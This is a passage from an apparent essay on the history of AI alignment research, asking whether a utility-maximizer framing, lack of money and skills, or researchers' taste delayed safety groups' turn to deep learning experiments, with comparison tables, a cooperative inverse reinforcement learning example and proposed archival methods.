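In 2014, people with modest budgets were running useful experiments on the failures of neural networks, so compute prices and a lack of money did not prevent such work. The networks of that time were also advanced enough to fail in interesting ways.

A safety researcher could still object that these were the wrong failures to study, because a biased facial analysis service will not resist being switched off. The two problems are more closely related than they look, since a machine that learns its goals from examples could get them wrong with just as much confidence. But someone could know every result in this section and still reasonably think the central problem lay elsewhere. Looking at people who worked on a different problem can't settle whether safety researchers thought so because they pictured AI as a utility maximizer or for some better reason.

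Hindsight also affects the choice of comparison, because these two fields are famous for early work on learned systems that succeeded. A fair sample would include groups that worried about the harms of technology in 2012 but never studied neural networks, and those groups are harder to find.

The difference in skills is even bigger. Szegedy and Goodfellow were already working on deep learning when they noticed that something was wrong. The security researchers came from outside, but they had been attacking classifiers for years before 2013, so attacking neural networks too was a small step. A mathematician at MIRI would have had to learn a new set of skills, whatever they believed about utility maximizers.

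## Telling framing apart from the other causes

Most of the direct evidence for the framing explanation comes from people looking back on their own thinking. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes how its writer came to expect a dangerous utility maximizer after reading Yudkowsky's blog posts and living with safety researchers for a few months. Language models later made this look less likely, since developers train them to reduce their errors and don't write a utility function into them. But the writer spent months looking for reasons to keep a high estimate of the probability of doom, partly for fear of losing standing among friends who shared it. If early researchers felt the same pressure, they could have kept expecting a utility maximizer after the evidence stopped supporting it.

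A critic in another forum discussion says the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Agent foundations researchers sometimes assumed unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between an AI's reasoning and the outside world. Real networks run on limited hardware, and researchers can inspect and change their internals. The critic had also been slow to leave theory, but says this was because speculating about agents was more fun than running experiments.

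That is an admission about taste, and taste can keep people working on theory whatever they believe about maximizers. An early contributor to agent foundations says something similar in the comments on *What just happened?*. The commenter sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI that companies are building, and calls agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

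### What defenders reply

Defenders of the early researchers say that the case for worrying about AI never depended on one method of building it. In the forum exchange *I don’t think the mainline doom arguments claim to be rooted*, one participant denies that deep learning was a core part of the main arguments. The other replies that people's reasons for first worrying may differ from their later reasons for thinking disaster likely. Only the early reasons matter for explaining the late turn to deep learning. Because those reasons were general, they gave researchers no particular cause to study neural networks, which is compatible with the framing explanation.

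A better defence is that utility functions were partly a teaching device. MIRI illustrated the danger with the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which an enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. One defender says MIRI would have used the scene even if neural networks could already fill buckets reliably, because it makes utility functions and off switches easier to picture. A paper full of utility functions is therefore weak evidence of what its author expected advanced AI to be like.

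The two sides also tend to argue about different claims. The weaker claim is that a very capable agent will behave roughly as if it were maximizing something. The stronger claim is that the machine will contain an explicit utility function from the start. The stronger claim makes neural networks look like the wrong kind of machine to study, but the weaker one applies to them too. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by a group mostly from MIRI, applied the weaker claim to neural networks and argued that training could produce one with a goal of its own. So thinking of agents as maximizers did not prevent people from thinking about deep learning. But the paper came five years after MIRI's first technical agenda, and it was another theoretical argument.

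A further problem for the framing explanation is that mainstream machine learning researchers, who were the ones doing deep learning, also thought in terms of maximizing a score. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that they expected people to set an AI's goals through a reward function, and that even giving it an instruction in plain English didn't fit their way of thinking. A defender of the framing explanation can answer that these researchers used rewards to train programs for narrow tasks, while safety researchers used utility functions to describe a finished superintelligence. That difference is real, but it means that the harmful part of the framing was the focus on a distant, finished machine rather than the idea of maximizing.

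### How framing can hide inside the other causes

Even if framing had a large effect, it could look like a shortage of skill or money. The simplest causal chain is:

picture of advanced AI → experiments that seem useful → people hired and money requested → skills and equipment → research done

Jan Leike's advice to would-be researchers shows how a group's research plan determines which skills it finds scarce: a group that wants logicians won't notice that it lacks engineers. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that the field needed people much more than money. His own team at DeepMind couldn't find enough people with machine learning doctorates who were excited about safety. But for MIRI's line of work, he thought the right background was probably a doctorate in logic.

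The same applies to requests for money. A commenter on *What just happened?* praises MIRI for planning to solve the theory first, instead of throwing money and compute at things it didn't understand. A group with that plan has no reason to ask for a computing cluster, so its records will show neither a cluster nor a refused request for one.

The amount of money available may have depended partly on what donors believed about AI. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* alleges that Open Philanthropy's funding followed mistaken forecasts of when AI would arrive and how likely disaster was. This claim concerns forecasts, not maximizers, and the writer posted it so that readers could try to refute it, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

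An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are 20 research groups, half of which picture AI as a maximizer.

| | Staffed by mathematicians | Staffed by machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the maximizer picture | 8 | 2 |
| Groups without it | 2 | 8 |

Suppose also that all the mathematicians do theory and all the machine learning researchers do experiments. Then 80% of the groups with the maximizer picture do theory, compared with 20% of the others. To control for skill, an analyst will compare only groups with the same kind of staff. Among the mathematicians, all do theory whether or not they have the picture, so framing seems to have no effect.

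If the picture led groups to hire mathematicians, the analyst has made a mistake. Framing caused the whole 60-point difference, and controlling for skill removed it. But the causes could also run the other way:

training → familiar tools → picture of advanced AI

Mathematicians may have chosen both theory and the maximizer picture because they had the tools for them, in which case framing had no effect. The same table fits both explanations, and the only way to tell them apart is to find out whether the maximizer picture or the mathematicians came first.

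Christiano's view of academic fields gives some support to the reverse path. He told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, that he thinks of a field as a set of tools and a shared idea of progress, rather than a set of problems. In computer science, he said, statisticians, theorists and experimenters attack the same problem in different ways. A decision theorist has a tool for analysing utility functions, and a reinforcement learning researcher has a tool for maximizing rewards. Either could easily come to see advanced AI as a machine that maximizes a score without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

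Krueger's case shows how easily the maximizer picture could spread. He had gone into deep learning without accepting that a superintelligence must want to take over, and he worried more that competition would drive people to replace themselves with AI. But in an email to his Montreal research group, reproduced in *Diary of a Doomer*, he explained the danger through "intelligent agents optimizing some arbitrary reward". So he isn't a clear example of someone free of that picture, and it didn't stop him from training networks.

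The end of the lag doesn't separate the causes either, because language models changed the framing, the incentives and the available experiments together. Around 2020 they gave researchers a capable system that took instructions in English, which weakened the idea that every advanced AI needs an explicit score. They also made alignment commercially useful, and *Diary of a Doomer* gives this usefulness, not curiosity or fear of extinction, as the reason the wider field took it up. Krueger remembers a period when professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time.

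### Six cases compared

The table brings together the groups whose money, equipment and staff are best documented. The entries for skill and framing are judgements.

| Group | Money | Compute | Machine learning skill | Framing | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | About $0.95 million a year | No cluster, but could afford graphics cards | Very little | Utility maximizer | Agent foundations |
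| MIRI, 2018 | $3.75 million a year | Ample for small experiments | Some, but not required of recruits | Goal-directed AI, with deep learning too opaque to make safe | Theory, and private software for an alternative to deep learning |
| FHI, 2014–2017 | Mostly tied to particular projects in 2014 | Little of its own | One or two people | Superintelligent maximizer | Philosophy and strategy, with one deep learning experiment |
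| Berkeley centre, 2016–2017 | $5.6 million over five years | University machines | Strong | A robot that maximizes a reward it doesn't fully know | Mathematical models and small simulations |
| OpenAI safety team, 2017 | Company budget and a $30 million grant to OpenAI | Hundreds of graphics cards in the company | Strong | A reward learned from people | Deep learning experiments |
| DeepMind safety team, 2017 | Company budget | Google's machines | Strong | A reward learned from people | Deep learning experiments and some theory |

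All six rows involve a machine that pursues a goal or maximizes a score, so that shared picture can't explain why only the last two groups mainly trained deep networks. The rows do differ in whether people thought experiments on existing systems would teach them much about a superintelligence. But the main evidence of what they believed is often the research they chose, so using the belief to explain that choice would be circular.

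MIRI had more money and compute in 2018 than in 2014 but still avoided deep learning, which is some evidence that a shortage of either was not the reason. Comparing MIRI with OpenAI is much less useful, because OpenAI had more money, more machines, different staff and a different view of deep learning, and any of these could explain the difference in their research. Companies such as OpenAI also attracted people who already wanted to run experiments.

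Six rows are too few to separate four possible causes, and the rows aren't independent. Leike worked at FHI before DeepMind, Christiano wrote agent foundations papers before joining OpenAI, and one foundation funded MIRI, FHI, Berkeley and OpenAI. The table also has no group that feared extinction, had plenty of machine learning skill and rejected the maximizer picture altogether. Such a group would be the most informative comparison, but it may not have existed before 2017.

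### Berkeley: skilled researchers with a reward to maximize

The effects of skill and framing are easiest to separate at Berkeley. Stuart Russell's colleagues there included Pieter Abbeel, who ran one of the leading groups in deep reinforcement learning. In June 2016, two months before the Berkeley centre opened, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Anca Dragan released *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

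Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer what reward the person seems to be pursuing. If a robot adopted that reward as its own after watching someone drink coffee every morning, it would mistakenly try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to help the person get coffee.

They therefore described the situation as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward,

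*R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are the actions of the human and the robot, and *θ* stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows *θ*. The robot starts with probabilities for its possible values and revises them as it watches.

They illustrate the game with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, while the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

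| The person makes | Value | The robot responds with | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that the person probably clearly prefers staples, and make 90 of them. The person does better to give up 0.02 now and make one of each, so that the robot infers a weak preference. A good teacher therefore behaves differently from an expert who is just doing the job, although inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that they behave the same way.

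Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a known kind of planning problem with hidden information, and tested their ideas in a small simulated world, neither of which required a deep network. Lack of skill can't explain the absence of deep learning in this case, since Abbeel's students were training deep networks to control robots at the time. Funding can't explain it either, because the paper came out before the centre's grant.

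Framing is a plausible explanation. If the danger is a machine that is certain of the wrong objective, a natural first step is to define a machine that is uncertain about its objective, and game theory is enough for that. Russell's background in an older branch of AI is also a plausible explanation. In addition, machine learning conferences publish many papers with just a definition, a proof and a small simulation, so students in the group could build careers without switching to deep networks.

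OpenAI and DeepMind started from nearly the same problem and trained deep networks to solve it. Leike said of their joint experiment that the long-term question was what objective a general AI should have, which was also Russell's question. The shared framing seems to have led both groups to ask where a machine's reward should come from, without determining how they tried to answer.

### Christiano's change of surroundings

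Paul Christiano chose the opposite method from the Berkeley group, and his surroundings seem to have strongly influenced that choice. According to *What just happened?*, he had been active on the forum LessWrong since 2010 and was doing substantial safety research by 2013. His doctorate, as Filan notes, was in learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples. It was closer to machine learning than most of the mathematics at MIRI, but it didn't involve training large networks.

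At OpenAI he had colleagues who trained neural networks every day. *What just happened?* describes a gap between the theory he was developing there and his daily work. The theory, iterated amplification, proposed combining many systems that imitate people into a more capable system that would still be safe. His daily work was mostly engineering for learning from human feedback. Good engineers and large computers make some projects much easier than others.

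Christiano later told Dwarkesh Patel that most machine learning consists of building a simple version, finding and fixing what goes wrong, and then scaling up. A researcher can hardly work this way without people and computers to build the simple version.

Christiano's departure from OpenAI, after about four years of running experiments there, fits the same explanation. In *AMA*, a question session from spring 2021, he said he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had always expected to return to that work and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it.

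But his beliefs had changed as well. In 2019 he told Wiblin and Harris that his picture of alignment had "changed a ton" in six years, because he had reasoned incorrectly about lots of things. He used to think that an AI would need to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. Later he thought it could be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term wishes and leave them able to correct its course. He also said his views were shifting a lot five years before the interview, but only a little three years before it. Most of the change therefore came before he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, so his new surroundings can't fully explain it.

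This change could easily have made experiments more attractive. In 2017, a few people could test whether a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip they liked, which nobody could do for a machine's understanding of humanity's long-term values. The framing explanation would predict this kind of change, although Christiano had not given up on rewards.

A sudden belief that AI was close is a less likely cause. He told Patel that in 2011 he expected no "insane AI" for ten years, and then a chance of about 1% a year. In 2016 he expected none for five years, and then a chance of 1–2% a year. In both forecasts the risk begins in 2021, and the yearly chance is only slightly higher in the second. These are rough recollections from years later, but they don't suggest that AlphaGo or anything else frightened him into changing direction.

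Christiano also disagreed with MIRI about what theory can achieve. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019), he said that many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. That is an optimistic view, so a loss of faith in mathematics doesn't explain why he turned to experiments.

His return to theory after OpenAI is the best clue to how these causes fit together. At the Alignment Research Center, he and three full-time colleagues were trying to define what makes a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour. This was theory about trained networks rather than idealized agents. His surroundings had affected whether he proved theorems or ran experiments, but he worked on neural networks in both places because he believed general AI might well be built with existing methods. The late turn to deep learning involves both the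 choice of method and the choice of subject, which may have different causes.

Leike went to FHI for about six months because his doctorate had been theoretical and he wanted to continue in that direction. He then changed his mind. He told Wiblin and Harris that few people had explored experimental safety research and that he found it easier to make progress there. He doesn't say whether he changed his mind before or after DeepMind became an option, but either way he could turn to deep learning without giving up his picture of an AI that maximizes a badly chosen objective.

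### How much one observation can show

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should shift someone between two explanations. Multiply the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose someone starts with even odds between framing and a shortage of resources, then learns that a safety group received far more money and still didn't train neural networks. This result might have a probability of 60% if framing was the cause and 20% if a shortage of resources was. It is three times as likely under framing, so the odds become three to one in favour of framing, a probability of 75%.

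A defender of the resource explanation will dispute the 20%. At MIRI, for example, the money arrived after the staff had settled into theory, and good machine learning researchers already had offers from the companies. A shortage in 2013 could therefore have left the institute doing theory in 2018, no matter how much money it had by then. The table shows how the result changes with this number when the probability under framing stays at 60%.

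| Probability of the result under a resource shortage | Likelihood ratio | New odds for framing | Probability of framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 60% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Two reasonable people can agree on everything that happened and still reach estimates of 86% and 50%. More facts about the group's budget won't settle this, because they disagree about what the group would have done if history had gone differently.

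The calculation also leaves out every other explanation. Suppose a taste for mathematics is a third possibility, equally likely at the start, and would also produce the observed result 60% of the time. Framing and taste then each have a probability of 43%, and a resource shortage has 14%. Framing is still three times as likely as a shortage, but it is no longer more likely than not. Much of the evidence in this debate similarly counts against a shortage without favouring framing over taste, doubt about deep learning or a deliberate strategy.

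It would also be a mistake to repeat the calculation for each new anecdote. Two independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise even odds to nine to one. But a group's budget, job adverts and director's essays all reflect the same few decisions, so the second and third may add very little evidence to the first.

### Records that could separate the explanations

Records from before people chose their topics would help most, because the explanations make different predictions about what those records contain. Some probably still exist in email archives and old application files, although FHI's closure in 2024 may have made its records harder to find.

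| Record | Framing | Shortage of money, compute or skill | Stigma | Doubt about deep learning | Deliberate choice of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated grant proposals | No experiments, even where donors would have paid | Requests for engineers or equipment that donors refused | No mention of extinction to mainstream funders | More requests for neural network research after each breakthrough | Experiments considered, then left to industry |
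| Rejected applications | Strong machine learning applicants refused as irrelevant | Few strong applicants, or no money for them | Strong candidates who withdrew or never applied | The same kind of applicant refused early and accepted later | Strong applicants directed to companies or universities |
| Hiring records | Posts for mathematicians from the start | Machine learning posts that stayed empty | Offers declined for fear of harm to a career | Requirements that follow deep learning's results | Posts for mathematicians, with reasons based on neglect |
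| Interviews with people who left | A new picture of AI, then a new topic | A new topic once they had colleagues and machines | A new topic once it was respectable | A new topic after a particular result | A new topic once theory seemed hopeless or others had taken it up |
| Early writings | Maximizers in the argument before the choice of topic | Complaints about missing staff or equipment | More worry in private than in public | Stated odds on rival methods | Arguments about neglect or about speeding AI up |

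Each kind of record is biased in its own way. Grant proposals, for example, reflect what applicants think donors will fund, so an early draft or internal budget would be better evidence of what researchers wanted. If a proposal doesn't request graphics cards, the researchers may not have wanted them, or they may have expected the donor to refuse.

Rejected applications would be especially useful evidence because they show what a group did when it had a real choice. A record of MIRI or FHI turning down a capable neural network researcher in 2013 would be better evidence than many later recollections, provided it gave the reasons, since a group might reject someone for being hard to work with. If there were no such applicants, the skills and stigma explanations would both become more plausible, and interviews with people who were machine learning students at the time could help to separate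 them.

Interviewers should ask people separately when they changed their view of AI, their research topic and their job. Published interviews with Christiano and Leike give only parts of this sequence. Interviewers would also need to talk to people who kept working on theory, because those who left are more likely to have changed their minds and may now see their old view as more of an obstacle than it was.

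Text analysis could begin with forum posts, emails and papers from about 2005 to 2014. Readers would have to judge whether each passage uses the maximizer as an illustration, a prediction or a premise for choosing research, ideally without knowing what the author went on to study. Just counting the words "utility function" would treat the *Fantasia* story as a forecast. Readers could then compare authors with the same training. If framing was the cause, people with mathematics doctorates who relied on the maximizer as a premise should have been less likely to take up neural networks later than those who didn't. There should be little difference between them if the cause was training.

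The small number of researchers is a harder limit, since only about ten people did technical safety research in 2014 and dividing them by training would leave groups of three or four. Including everyone who argued about AI risk on the forums would give a much larger sample, but most of those people never had to choose a research topic.
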